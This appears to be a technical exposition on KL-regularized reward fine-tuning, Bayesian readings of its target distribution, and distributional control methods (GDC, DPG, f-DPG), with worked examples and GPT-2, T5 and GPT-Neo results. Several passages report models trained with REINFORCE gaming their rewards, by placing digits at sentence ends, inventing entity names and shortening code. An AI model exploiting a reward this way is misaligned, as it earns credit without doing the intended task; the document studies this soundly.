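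The choice between raw scores and log probabilities also matters when there are several rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of counting as helpful and a 90% chance of counting as harmless, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores add up to the same total for both. Summing log probabilities favours the first response, which is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects if the two judgments are independent. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless, their version of the log-probability sum did better than summed raw scores at every level of KL divergence they tested, as judged by another AI model.

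A developer may want half of a model's biographies to be about women. No single biography can meet or violate this requirement, so it doesn't define an event for each output. The natural update resembles Jeffrey conditioning, which sets the probability of a proposition to a new value and leaves probabilities conditional on the proposition or its negation unchanged. If 10% of the base model's biographies are about women, each of these becomes 5 times as likely and each of the others 5/9 as likely, so the odds between the two groups change by a factor of nine.

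Unlike a likelihood ratio, that factor depends on the prior. If a base model already wrote half its biographies about women, the demand would not change it, while evidence with a likelihood ratio of nine would move it from 50% to 90%. Repeating the demand also has no effect, whereas a second piece of equally strong evidence would shift the model further. Korbak's thesis describes both binary scores and demanded averages as conditioning on constraints, but for averages "conditioning" has this looser meaning.

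### β as the weight of the evidence

Halving β squares the likelihood, which has the same effect as observing the event twice, independently. For the two texts that a classifier scored at 0.9 and 0.3, the odds between them shift by a factor of 3 at β = 1, 9 at β = 0.5, and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, at β = 0.1. Training at β = 0.1 counts one classifier's single estimate ten times, which would be right if ten independent readers had all found the text inoffensive.

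The weights 1/β also add up over successive rounds of tuning when each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, which is why ten rounds at β = 1 matched one at β = 0.1 in the previous section. Korbak's thesis treats this as an advantage. It describes pretraining with feedback, supervised fine-tuning, prompting and RLHF as layers, each conditioning on further evidence about human preferences and "using today's posterior as tomorrow's prior". This is sound when each layer brings new information. A second round with the same reward model counts the same labels again, so it makes the model more extreme without adding any evidence.

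When the reward is a classifier's log probability, setting β = 1 gives it the weight that Bayes' rule gives a log likelihood. Most rewards have no such natural scale. Even Bradley–Terry scores, whose differences are log odds, lose that meaning when developers rescale them, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Developers then have to choose β on other grounds.

Statisticians have met this problem outside machine learning. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, ask how to update beliefs about an unknown quantity without a probability model for the data. Someone estimating a median, for example, may know only that a guess θ should incur a loss of |θ − x| for each data point x. Their answer is

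posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · exp(−w · loss(θ, x))

where w is a positive weight. With the reward as a negative loss and w = 1/β, this has the same form as the target distribution. They argue for it from coherence: updating on two pieces of data together must give the same result as updating on one and then the other. From this requirement they derive a rule that minimizes the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. The KL penalty and the exponential can therefore be justified without an optimality event. The ordinary Bayesian update is the special case in which the loss is the negative log likelihood and w is 1.

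Their framework also covers information that falls outside any probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is "close to 0". A reward is often information of this kind, because a language model assigns probabilities to texts but not to a labeler's approval of them.

Outside the special case, the weight w is not determined. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that w must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its meaning as a set of probabilities. In one method suggested by Bissiri and colleagues, which carries over easily to fine-tuning, the analyst states how far a particular comparison should shift the odds. If a developer thinks one extra unit of reward should multiply the odds of one output against another by 20, β must be 1/ln 20, or about 0.33. In practice, developers more often choose β by its effect on training,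 and Korbak, Perez and Buckley concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on such settings.

### A posterior over outputs

In Bissiri and colleagues' framework, θ is an unknown quantity, such as a median, and more data should concentrate the posterior around its true value. The x in the target distribution is instead a text that the model may produce, and there is usually no true x to discover. A target that puts 73% on correct answers describes how often a model should produce them, which need not be anyone's degree of belief in them.

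*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses both kinds of posterior. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, an ideal predictor forms a posterior over the tasks that might have produced them, then averages their predictions. With more examples, it becomes more certain of the task. For reward fine-tuning, Fan describes the optimum as a "Gibbs posterior over outputs" and exp(r(x)/β) as a pseudo-likelihood. This posterior narrows when β falls, even without new examples.

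The target distribution is also not a posterior over reward functions. An RLHF team unsure what people want could keep a distribution over possible rewards and narrow it with each new comparison. Teams usually fit one reward model and treat its scores as given, so the formula for the target is the same whether the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons or 5 million. This account also has no posterior over the network's parameters θ, because they specify the approximation πθ and are not unknown facts.

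### Uncertainty about the reward

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows what can go wrong when someone mistakes such a posterior for an agent's beliefs. It distinguishes control, where the agent knows how its actions lead to rewards, from RL, where it has to find out. Its simplest example has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Every other action gives slightly less than 1.

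An agent that will play many times should try action 2 immediately. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing it. If the reward is −2, the agent has received 3 less than it would have from action 1 and never chooses action 2 again, so the average loss is 1.5. The criticized "RL as inference" approach instead exponentiates each action's expected reward, which is 0 for action 2. With 100 actions, no prior preference among them and β = 0.1, the agent picks action 2 about once in 2 million tries. Yet action 2 has a 50% probability of being the best, so the "posterior" over optimal actions is very different from the agent's actual uncertainty about which action is optimal.

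Their fix, K-learning, averages the exponentiated reward over the agent's uncertainty instead of exponentiating the average reward. For action 2 at β = 0.1, this is the average of e²⁰ and e⁻²⁰, or about 240 million, compared with 22,000 for action 1. The agent then picks action 2 about 99% of the time. In a harder test, an agent had to move right at every step across a grid to find the only positive reward. K-learning scaled well to large grids, while soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm of the type they criticize, did not.

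This criticism does not affect the derivation of π*. When r is a fixed function that a program can evaluate for any text, the reward is known, and π* is the exact optimum of the stated objective. O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves accept the inference view as a way to understand the structure of algorithms, as long as nobody interprets its probabilities as the agent's probability that an action is optimal.

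The criticism does apply to two kinds of uncertainty that the objective leaves out. First, a training algorithm has to find the high-reward texts by sampling, and the formula for the target doesn't direct it to explore where the rewards are least known. Second, the reward model's scores may themselves be uncertain. If a strange text scores 0 because people might love it or hate it, the target treats it the same as a text that everybody finds mediocre. K-learning, which favours uncertain actions because trying them is informative, would be a poor remedy in a deployed chatbot. Without further feedback, it would only steer the model toward texts whose quality is least known.

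### Is every model a posterior?

By the reverse formula in the previous section, any model with full support is the posterior for some reward. Calling a fine-tuned model a posterior therefore has no content if the reward was worked out afterwards from the model's own probabilities. The same problem arises with Bayes' rule in general, since a suitable likelihood can turn any full-support prior over finitely many hypotheses into any posterior. An inference has content when someone fixes the prior and the likelihood before looking at the result.

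Reward fine-tuning does fix them beforehand, so a trained model can fail to match the posterior. In the five-output example, outputs 1 and 2 are both correct, and the second is 2.2 times as likely under the base model. The posterior for correctness keeps that ratio at every β, so a trained model that produced the two equally often would not match it. To match the posterior, a model must satisfy the log-odds rule from the previous section for every pair of outputs, with the same β.

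A literal likelihood imposes further constraints. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) finds that if a KL-regularized update is exactly a Bayesian posterior within a single joint distribution over outputs and signals, the reward is determined up to a constant for each context. It must equal β times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability after the signal to its probability before, plus that constant. Suppose readers give a thumbs up to one text 90% of the time and to another 30% of the time. Conditioning on a thumbs up multiplies the odds of the first text relative to the second by 3. The chances of a thumbs down must then be 10% and 70%, so conditioning on a thumbs down divides the same odds by 7. Two reward functions chosen freely, one for each signal, need not satisfy this relation.

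The view can also account for a pattern that its proponents thought it did not explain. Korbak, Perez and Buckley list as an open problem the finding that, during RLHF, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. Suppose that the rewards of the base model's outputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The target's average reward is then higher by s²/β, and its divergence from the base model is s²/(2β²), which together give

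gain in reward = s · √(2 · KL(π*‖π0))

A policy that stayed close to the targets as β decreased would show this pattern. Other training paths might produce it too, so the match is weak evidence that real policies follow the targets. A sharper test would compare the odds of individual outputs before and after training, because β would be the only free parameter, even if it were fitted afterwards.

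## Training toward an explicit target distribution

In KL-regularized RL, a developer chooses a reward and a value of β, and the target distribution follows from them. Khalifa and colleagues, whose GPT-2 experiments illustrated collapse in the first section, specify the target first. In their method, generation with distributional control (GDC), they decide what the model's outputs should be like as a whole, derive a target distribution from those decisions, and then train a model to match it.

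### From desired averages to a target

A developer using GDC first chooses features. A feature φ(x) assigns a number to each text, usually 1 if the text has some property and 0 otherwise. The developer then sets a desired average for each feature. In an example from the paper, φ₁(x) is 1 if a text is about sports, φ₂(x) is 1 if it mentions a female character, and the desired averages are 1 and 0.5. Every text must then be about sports, and half must mention a female character. Statisticians call such requirements moment constraints.

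Many distributions meet these demands. A model that alternated between two fixed sentences about sports, only one of which mentioned a woman, would do so. GDC picks the distribution that stays closest to the base model:

p = the distribution c with the smallest KL(c‖π0), among all those with the desired averages

This step is called an information projection. With a uniform distribution in place of the base model, it becomes the maximum entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957 for finding the least specific distribution that fits known averages.

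The solution has a familiar form:

P(x) = π0(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

p(x) = P(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of P(x) over all texts

P is the unnormalized target, and each λ is a weight that makes texts with the corresponding feature more or less likely. With the reward λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …, KL-regularized RL at β = 1 would have the same optimum. In GDC, however, users choose the desired average of each feature, and the method finds the weights that produce those averages.

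If a yes-or-no feature has a desired average of 1, no finite weight can achieve it, because some probability always remains on the texts that fail, whereas the exact target gives them zero probability. When every constraint is of this kind, P(x) is π0(x) for texts that satisfy all the constraints and 0 for the rest, so the target is the filtered model.

### Solving for two weights

With a single yes-or-no feature, λ is the desired log odds minus the base model's log odds. In the previous section's example, where biographies of women rose from 10% to 50%, λ is ln 9, or about 2.20. Finding two or more weights requires solving for them together.

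Suppose that a model writes biographies, of which 20% are about scientists and 42% are about women, but only a tenth of the scientists are women. The developer wants half the biographies to be about women and half to be about scientists. Let u be the factor exp(λ) for women and v the factor for scientists. The total for women must equal the total for men, and the total for scientists must equal the total for everyone else:

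0.02uv + 0.40u = 0.18v + 0.40

0.02uv + 0.18v = 0.40u + 0.40

Adding the two equations gives uv = 20, and subtracting one from the other gives v = 2.22u. The solution is u = 3 and v = 6.67, so the weights are 1.10 for women and 1.90 for scientists.

| Biographies | Base model | Factor | Base × factor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women scientists | 0.02 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| Men scientists | 0.18 | 6.67 | 1.20 | 0.375 |
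| Other women | 0.40 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.375 |
| Other men | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.125 |

The third column of numbers adds up to Z = 3.2. The target meets both demands, but three quarters of its scientists are still men. Neither demand covers the gender balance among scientists, so the target keeps the base model's association between gender and profession. The developer could remove this association by adding a third feature for women scientists, with a desired average of 0.25.

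If the developer had asked only that half the biographies be about women, the weight for women would have been 0.32. The second demand raises it to 1.10, because raising the share of scientists also raises the share of men. In an appendix, Khalifa and colleagues state that a developer who adds a demand later can reuse the weights already found. In this example, the old weight can serve only as a starting point, because it changes when the second demand is added. Projecting onto the first demand and then onto both still gives the right distribution.

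### Why there is only one answer

Take any distribution c that has the desired averages, which we can write as μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Subtracting its divergence from the target from its divergence from the base model gives

KL(c‖π0) − KL(c‖p) = E[log(p(x)/π0(x))] = λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + … − log Z, with x drawn from c

The right side depends on c only through its averages, so it is the same for every distribution that meets the demands. The target p is one of them, and its divergence from itself is zero, so the right side must equal KL(p‖π0). Therefore

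KL(c‖π0) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖π0)

This is the Pythagorean identity, with KL divergences in place of squared lengths. It makes the solution p unique, because any other distribution c that satisfies the constraints has a positive KL(c‖p) and is farther from the base model by exactly that amount. The identity also holds when every output must pass a check, which is why the previous sections could split the KL divergence between a repetitive, always-correct model and the base model into a part due to being correct and a part due to ignoring other correct answers.

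In the biography example, a model could also meet both demands by giving each of the four groups a probability of 0.25. Its divergence from the base model would be 0.479 nats, compared with 0.335 for the target. The difference, 0.144 nats, is this model's divergence from the target.

### Every output or the average

A program can reward a single text for being about sports, but a requirement that half the texts mention a woman applies only to the whole collection. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes the same point about matching any target distribution. Without a KL penalty, a fixed reward for mentioning a woman gives the highest expected reward when 100% of texts mention one, and a fixed penalty gives the highest when 0% do.

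With the KL penalty, a fixed reward can produce the desired average only if the weight is first computed for the specific base model.

### Estimating the weights from samples

A real language model has far too many possible texts for anyone to solve the equations exactly. Khalifa and colleagues estimate the weights by self-normalized importance sampling. They draw texts from the base model and give each one an importance weight of exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …), which is P(x)/π0(x). The estimated average of a feature under the target is

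(sum of importance weight × feature) / (sum of importance weights)

Dividing by the sum of the importance weights removes the need to know Z. The same batch of texts works for every choice of the λs, so gradient descent can adjust them until the estimated averages match the desired ones.

Suppose 740 of 10,000 sampled biographies are about women. The estimated proportion about women is 740e^λ/(740e^λ + 9,260), which equals one half when λ is 2.53. The 740 biographies then carry as much weight as the other 9,260 combined, so the estimate depends heavily on a small part of the sample. If a feature never appears in the sample, its estimated average is zero for every λ, so the method cannot raise it.

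Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, use the same closest-distribution target and find the weights by maximizing

λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂ + … − log(average of exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …) over the sample)

The slope of this function in each direction is the gap between the desired average and the estimated one, so the function is flat exactly where they match. It is also concave, so a standard solver cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Khalifa and colleagues instead minimize the squared gaps and stop when their sum falls below 0.01. This tolerance is loose enough that if the only desired average is 50%, the program could stop at 40%, and the model would then train toward a target that is itself 10 percentage points off.

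### Training without samples from the target

Once the weights are known, a program can calculate P(x) for any text, and the ratio P(x)/P(y) gives the relative odds of two texts. But the program still cannot draw texts from the target. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) had faced this problem in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* while trying to train sequence models on little data. They multiplied a weak model by exponentiated features to get a better but unnormalized model, then needed an ordinary model that could generate from it. GDC adopts their solution, the distributional policy gradient (DPG).

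DPG minimizes the forward KL, KL(p‖πθ). Because p is fixed, only one part of this divergence depends on the policy:

KL(p‖πθ) = (a constant) − the sum over all x of p(x) · log πθ(x)

Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters θ change. To reduce the divergence, training should move the parameters along

the sum over all x of p(x) · ∇log πθ(x)

This is an average over texts drawn from the target. If such texts were available, following it would be ordinary supervised training on them. Multiplying and dividing by πθ(x), and replacing p(x) with P(x)/Z, turns it into an average over texts drawn from the policy:

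(1/Z) · E[ (P(x)/πθ(x)) · ∇log πθ(x) ], with x drawn from πθ

Everything inside the average is now computable. The program samples a text from the policy, calculates the ratio P(x)/πθ(x), and raises the text's log probability in proportion to that ratio. The ratio corrects for sampling from the policy instead of the target by giving large weights to texts that the policy produces too rarely. The factor 1/Z rescales every step equally, so the step size can absorb it.

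In the biography example, training starts with the policy equal to the base model. The weights are 20 for women scientists, 6.67 for men scientists, 3 for other women and 1 for other men, with an average of 3.2. Training pushes up the probability of every sampled text, but probabilities must sum to one, so on balance the last two groups, whose weights are below average, become less likely. As the policy produces more women scientists, their weight shrinks. It reaches 3.2 when they make up 12.5% of the biographies, as they do in the target distribution, where every weight is 3.2. If they made up 25%, their weight would be 1.6, which is below average.

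REINFORCE has the same update rule, with a reward R(x) in place of the ratio. When P(x) is the reward, a text's weight does not shrink as the policy produces it more often, and the best policy always writes the text with the highest P(x). This is why GPT-2 wrote the sentence about community journalism 10,000 times.

### Choosing where to sample

Parshakova and colleagues found that this version of DPG had difficulty converging, probably in part because each update changes the distribution that the next samples come from. They had more success with an off-policy version, which draws texts from a separate model q, called the proposal, and weights each text by P(x)/q(x). The proposal stays fixed until the policy predicts held-out data better than the proposal does, and then a copy of the policy replaces it.

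One test of DPG used strings of 30 random bits that had to contain a fixed pattern. With 500 training strings, models trained with DPG produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the initial model, compared with about 225 times for models trained on samples from the target. With 20,000 training strings, the initial model was already good and neither method helped. DPG thus did about as well as training on samples from the target, which was possible here because the setting was simple.

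Khalifa and colleagues had no held-out data from the target, so they estimate which model is closer to it. This requires Z, which they get from the same samples:

Z = E[P(x)/q(x)], with x drawn from q

KL(p‖πθ) = −log Z + (1/Z) · E[ (P(x)/q(x)) · log(P(x)/πθ(x)) ], with x drawn from q

The normalizing constant Z depends only on the target p and stays fixed during training, so a running average over all of training steadily improves its estimate. After each round of samples, KL-adaptive DPG compares KL(p‖πθ) with KL(p‖q) and replaces the proposal q with the current policy πθ if the policy is closer to p.

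Adapting the proposal matters most for rare features. About 8 in 100,000 GPT-2 texts contain "Wikileaks", so a round of 20,480 texts from GPT-2 would include one or two, and the rest would have zero weight. If a tenth of the proposal's texts contained the word, the round would include about 2,000 of them. When Khalifa and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed proposals on three words, the adaptive ones converged much faster, and the gap was larger for rarer words.

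### A weight, not a reward

Since P(x)/πθ(x) takes the place of the reward in REINFORCE, DPG looks like a way of maximizing its average. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that it is not. When a reward Rθ(x) depends on the policy's own parameters, changing them affects both which texts the policy writes and how much each text earns. The gradient of the average reward therefore has two terms:

∇E[Rθ(x)] = E[Rθ(x) · ∇log πθ(x)] + E[∇Rθ(x)], with x drawn from πθ

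An ordinary reward does not depend on θ, so the second term is zero. In KL-regularized RL, the reward with the penalty included is r(x) − β log πθ(x)/π0(x)), which does depend on θ. Its gradient is −β∇log πθ(x). The average of ∇log πθ(x) over texts sampled from the policy is zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is always one. The second term is therefore still zero, and an ordinary RL algorithm can treat the penalty as part of the reward.

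For DPG it does not vanish. The average weight is

E[P(x)/πθ(x)] = the sum over all x of πθ(x) · P(x)/πθ(x) = the sum over all x of P(x) = Z

Every policy with full support has the same average weight. In the biography example, it is 3.2 for the base model, the target and anything in between. The gradient of this average is therefore zero, and the extra term exactly cancels the step that DPG takes. Training that maximized the ratio as a reward would leave the policy unchanged. DPG follows only the remaining term because it is the gradient of a different quantity, the divergence from the target.

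### Subtracting Z

Both methods estimate the gradient from a batch of samples at each step, and this estimate can be very noisy. Even when the policy matches the target, DPG pushes up the probability of every text it samples, with a weight of Z. These pushes cancel on average, but not within a batch.

RL algorithms commonly reduce such noise by subtracting a baseline, typically the average reward. This leaves the expected step unchanged, again because the average of ∇log πθ(x) is zero. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues apply the idea to DPG, where the average weight is Z, so the weight becomes P(x)/πθ(x) − Z. With a separate proposal it becomes

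P(x)/q(x) − Z · πθ(x)/q(x)

In RL the average reward changes with every update and has to be estimated afresh, while Z stays the same.

At the start of the biography example, the new weights are 16.8 for women scientists, 3.47 for men scientists, −0.2 for other women and −2.2 for other men. Training now directly lowers the probability of texts that are too common. When the policy matches the target, every weight is zero, so no sampled text changes the policy.

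### Experiments with GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, using texts of at most 40 tokens. In 17 tasks, every text had to pass a check. Nine of these tasks required a particular word, four required a word from a topic list such as politics or computers, and four required a particular label from a classifier. The target each time was the filtered model. Across the tasks, GDC came closest to the target and produced the most varied texts. Texts from KL-regularized RL in the style of Ziegler and colleagues passed the checks slightly more often, but its training was less stable, and the texts lacked variety in five of the 17 tasks.

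GDC did not reach a pass rate of 100%. To find out why, the team sampled a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They trained GPT-2 on about 4,000 of these with ordinary supervised learning. The model that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its samples, and further training raised the rate only because the model memorized the examples. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from fitting the filtered model with a network that writes one token at a time, rather than from DPG. But the training set was small, and GDC later reached 65% for the same word, so 56% is not a firm upper limit.

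To test constraints on averages, "A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation" first trained GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. The resulting model wrote about women 7.4% of the time. The paper identified gender from pronouns and professions from word lists.

| Demand | Desired | Before | After GDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, as the only demand | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
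| Four professions at once: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Four professions at once: business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Four professions at once: sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| All scientists, half women: science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| All scientists, half women: women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

All the averages moved in the right direction, but those that started far from their targets fell short. (The paper's main text gives 35.6% instead of 36.7% for women.) The loose tolerance on the weights may explain much of the shortfall for women, since a search that started at 7.4% would have stopped soon after 40%. It cannot explain the result for science in the four-profession task, where the gap of 20 percentage points is a squared error of 0.04, four times the tolerance. Either the policy failed to reach its target or the estimated weights were poor. Poor weights are plausible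 because a sample of 20,000 biographies would have contained only about 300 scientists.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues ran ten tasks on the same small GPT-2 to test the effect of subtracting Z. Six were checks on individual texts, two were demands on averages, and two combined both kinds. They compared GDC with REINFORCE and Ziegler-style tuning only on the first six, because neither of those methods has a way to state a desired average. When the demand was for positive sentiment, they obtained:

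| Model | Positive texts | KL(target‖policy) | KL(policy‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17% | 2.06 | 0.01 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 153.75 | 80.07 |
| Ziegler-style | 98% | 5.70 | 5.98 |
| GDC | 59% | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| GDC with Z subtracted | 60% | 1.67 | 1.88 |

By the measure in the middle column, the Ziegler-style model was farther from the filtered model than untouched GPT-2 was, even though nearly all its texts were positive. Two details weaken this comparison. First, the middle column is the quantity that DPG minimizes, while KL-regularized RL minimizes the reverse KL to a different target, a difference the next section examines. Second, Ziegler-style tuning adjusts β to keep the KL from the base model near a preset value, which both teams set to 6 nats for every task. The filtered model for positive sentiment is only about 1.8 nats from the base model. The adjustment would have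 kept weakening the penalty until the model had drifted more than three times as far as necessary, so the result reflects a poor setting at least as much as a flaw in the method.

The table also reflects poorly on GDC. By the coin formula for yes-or-no rewards, raising the share of positive texts from 17% to 60% requires a divergence of about 0.46 nats. The GDC models diverged by four times that amount, slightly more than the filtered model would require to make every text positive, so training had evidently changed much besides sentiment.

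Subtracting Z made little difference to that task, but it helped overall. The model met the demands better in seven of the ten tasks and stayed closer to the base model in all ten. It also ended closer to the target in nine, although the figure in the paper's caption is ten. The benefit was clearest with small batches. When every text had to contain "amazing", GDC with Z subtracted reached a 50% pass rate after about 1 million samples at a batch size of 256, while GDC without the subtraction never reached 50%. With Z subtracted, a batch size of 2,048 required 4 million samples, so the less noisy steps let small batches reach the same pass rate with fewer samples.

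Most of these results come from a single run per setting, and the estimated divergences are not always reliable. For "WikiLeaks", the reported KL(target‖policy) is 0.00 for a Ziegler-style model that left the word out of 32% of its texts. A model with zero divergence would match the target exactly and always include the word. Importance sampling can produce this kind of error when the proposal rarely generates the texts that contribute most to the estimate.

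### A target for every prompt

GDC as described so far trains a model to generate text without a prompt. Most uses of language models begin with a prompt, such as a sentence to translate, and each prompt c has its own target p_c and normalizing constant Z_c. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extends DPG to this case by minimizing the average of KL(p_c‖πθ) over prompts. The weight becomes P_c(x)/(Z_c · πθ(x)).

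Z_c varies between prompts, so it can no longer be absorbed into the step size. Suppose the base model passes a check half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another. Without division by Z_c, the easy prompt would have 50 times as much influence on training. Conditional DPG estimates Z_c for each prompt from a small batch of the policy's outputs. This corrects the imbalance only when at least one output passes. If the model succeeds 0.6% of the time on a prompt, ten samples would include no passing output 94% of the time, and the prompt would then contribute nothing to that update.

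In their translation task, a small version of Google's T5 model had to translate English number words into French as digits, writing "2" where it would normally write "deux". Conditional DPG raised the share of translations that did so from 0.6% to about 70%, with almost no loss of quality by a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The model trained with REINFORCE put all the digits at the end of the sentence, which earned the reward but ruined the translations. Ziegler-style tuning barely changed the model.

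They also trained the model to write news summaries that named at least four people, places or other entities, all of which had to appear in the article. Conditional DPG produced more such names, with a larger share of them correct, and the summaries became more similar to human ones although training never used human summaries. REINFORCE added many names that were irrelevant or invented. For Python code, the share of functions that compiled rose from about 40% to about 65% with GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model. REINFORCE again led to a shortcut, with shorter functions that had fewer chances for error.

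A version that used one constant in place of Z_c did much worse on summaries but only slightly worse on code. This fits the theory, since Z_c varied more between articles than between programming tasks. In all of these tasks, the constraint applied to each output individually. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues left constraints on averages over a prompted model's outputs to future work.

### Later work

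The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, but Smith and colleagues have since applied the approach to models with up to 9 billion parameters that generate proteins, images or text, with hundreds of desired averages at once. One of their two methods estimates the weights and then runs ordinary KL-regularized RL with λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + … as the reward. In a simulation, it failed with more than 30 desired averages because no reweighting of the sampled outputs could match them all. The other method skips estimating the weights and instead minimizes the squared gaps between actual and desired averages plus a small multiple of the KL divergence from the base model. It worked with up to 1,000 desired averages, but the actual averages only approach the desired values as the multiple shrinks.

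DPG also has a use outside fine-tuning. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as a way to train a proposal, a model whose samples help estimate another distribution.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, extend the idea of a target distribution to most language-model training. In their account, pretraining matches the distribution of the training data, and RL with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty moves toward the current policy conditioned on success. That second target depends on the policy, so it shifts with every update, and random errors in one step carry over into the next step's target. They prove that, under certain conditions, such errors reduce the variety of a model's outputs on average, even when they favour no particular output.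 GDC computes its target once from the base model, so the target stays fixed even if a bad update moves the policy away from it.

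## The choice of divergence

Few policies match their target exactly, so the result of training depends on which divergence the algorithm uses to measure the difference. In KL-regularized RL, this fitting divergence is the reverse KL, KL(πθ‖π*), while the penalty is KL(πθ‖π0). The fitting divergence can be changed without changing the target π*, which depends on the penalty.

Suppose we penalize the policy by β · KL(π0‖πθ), which is the forward direction. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must leave the objective unchanged, so r(x) + β · π0(x)/π(x) must equal the same constant c for every output. Therefore

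π(x) = β · π0(x) / (c − r(x))

where c is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. If correct answers earn 1, others earn 0, the base model is right half the time and β is 0.1, this policy is wrong about 5% of the time. With the usual penalty, the optimum is wrong about 0.005% of the time. Both optima keep the base model's odds between outputs that earn the same reward.

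### Two peaks and one bell curve

The fitting divergence matters most when the policy cannot represent the target. Suppose that a question has good short answers and good long ones. Under the target, half the answers have lengths that follow a bell curve around 120 words, and the other half follow one around 180 words, each with a standard deviation of 10 words. The policy can produce only a single bell curve, so it must either copy one peak or spread out over both:

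| Policy | Reverse KL, KL(policy‖target) | Forward KL, KL(target‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies one peak: centre 180, standard deviation 10 | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Covers both: centre 150, standard deviation 31.6 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs. A policy that copies the long peak almost never writes a short answer, so missing the short peak barely affects the average. Each long answer is twice as likely under this policy as under the target, which gives a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69. The broad policy has a higher reverse KL because a quarter of its answers have between 140 and 160 words, a range that contains only 2% of the target's probability.

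Forward KL averages over the target's outputs. Half of these are short answers that the one-peak policy almost never gives, so that policy's forward KL is very high. Researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". In this example, mass-covering leads the broad policy to give many answers of a length that the target rarely produces.

If the policy could produce two peaks, both divergences would have the same optimum, the target itself, but they would still penalize small departures from it differently. Suppose a policy gives zero probability to a family of answers that makes up 1% of the target and keeps the target's proportions among the rest. Its forward KL is infinite, but its reverse KL is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the KL-regularized objective is only about 0.01β below its maximum.

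### A pseudo-reward for every divergence

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended DPG so that it can fit any computable target with any of a large family of divergences. An f-divergence starts from a convex function f with f(1) = 0. For a target p that gives every text some probability,

D_f(πθ‖p) = E[ f(πθ(x)/p(x)) ], with x drawn from p

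Choosing f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL. The family also includes total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both the policy and the target with their average.

To find the gradient, write the divergence as a sum of p(x) · f(πθ(x)/p(x)) over all texts and differentiate. The factor p(x) cancels, which leaves

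∇D_f(πθ‖p) = E[ f′(πθ(x)/p(x)) · ∇log πθ(x) ], with x drawn from πθ

The method, f-DPG, therefore works like REINFORCE with −f′(πθ(x)/p(x)) in place of the reward. Go and colleagues call this quantity a pseudo-reward, because it changes as the policy changes. The table shows its value for three kinds of text, shifted by a constant so that it is zero when the policy and target agree:

| Text | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
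|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes it 100 times too rarely | 99 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Policy writes it 100 times too often | −0.99 | −4.6 | −0.68 | −0.5 |
| Target rules it out | −1 | −∞ | −0.69 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives very large weight to texts that the policy makes much less likely than the target does, so a single such sample can dominate a batch. Reverse KL penalizes texts that the target makes unlikely. It cannot be used to fit a filtered model, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that sometimes fails the filter's check. Jensen–Shannon avoids both extremes but depends more on a good estimate of Z. An error in Z only rescales the forward-KL column and shifts the reverse-KL column by a constant, but it changes the point at which a text counts as too common under Jensen–Shannon and total variation.

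Go and colleagues compared the four divergences mostly on the smallest GPT-2. One target was the optimum of KL-regularized RL for positive sentiment, at β = 0.1. Fitting this target with reverse KL gave the most positive texts and the lowest reverse KL, but the other three divergences did not improve and the texts became less varied. Fitting with any of the other three reduced all four divergences.

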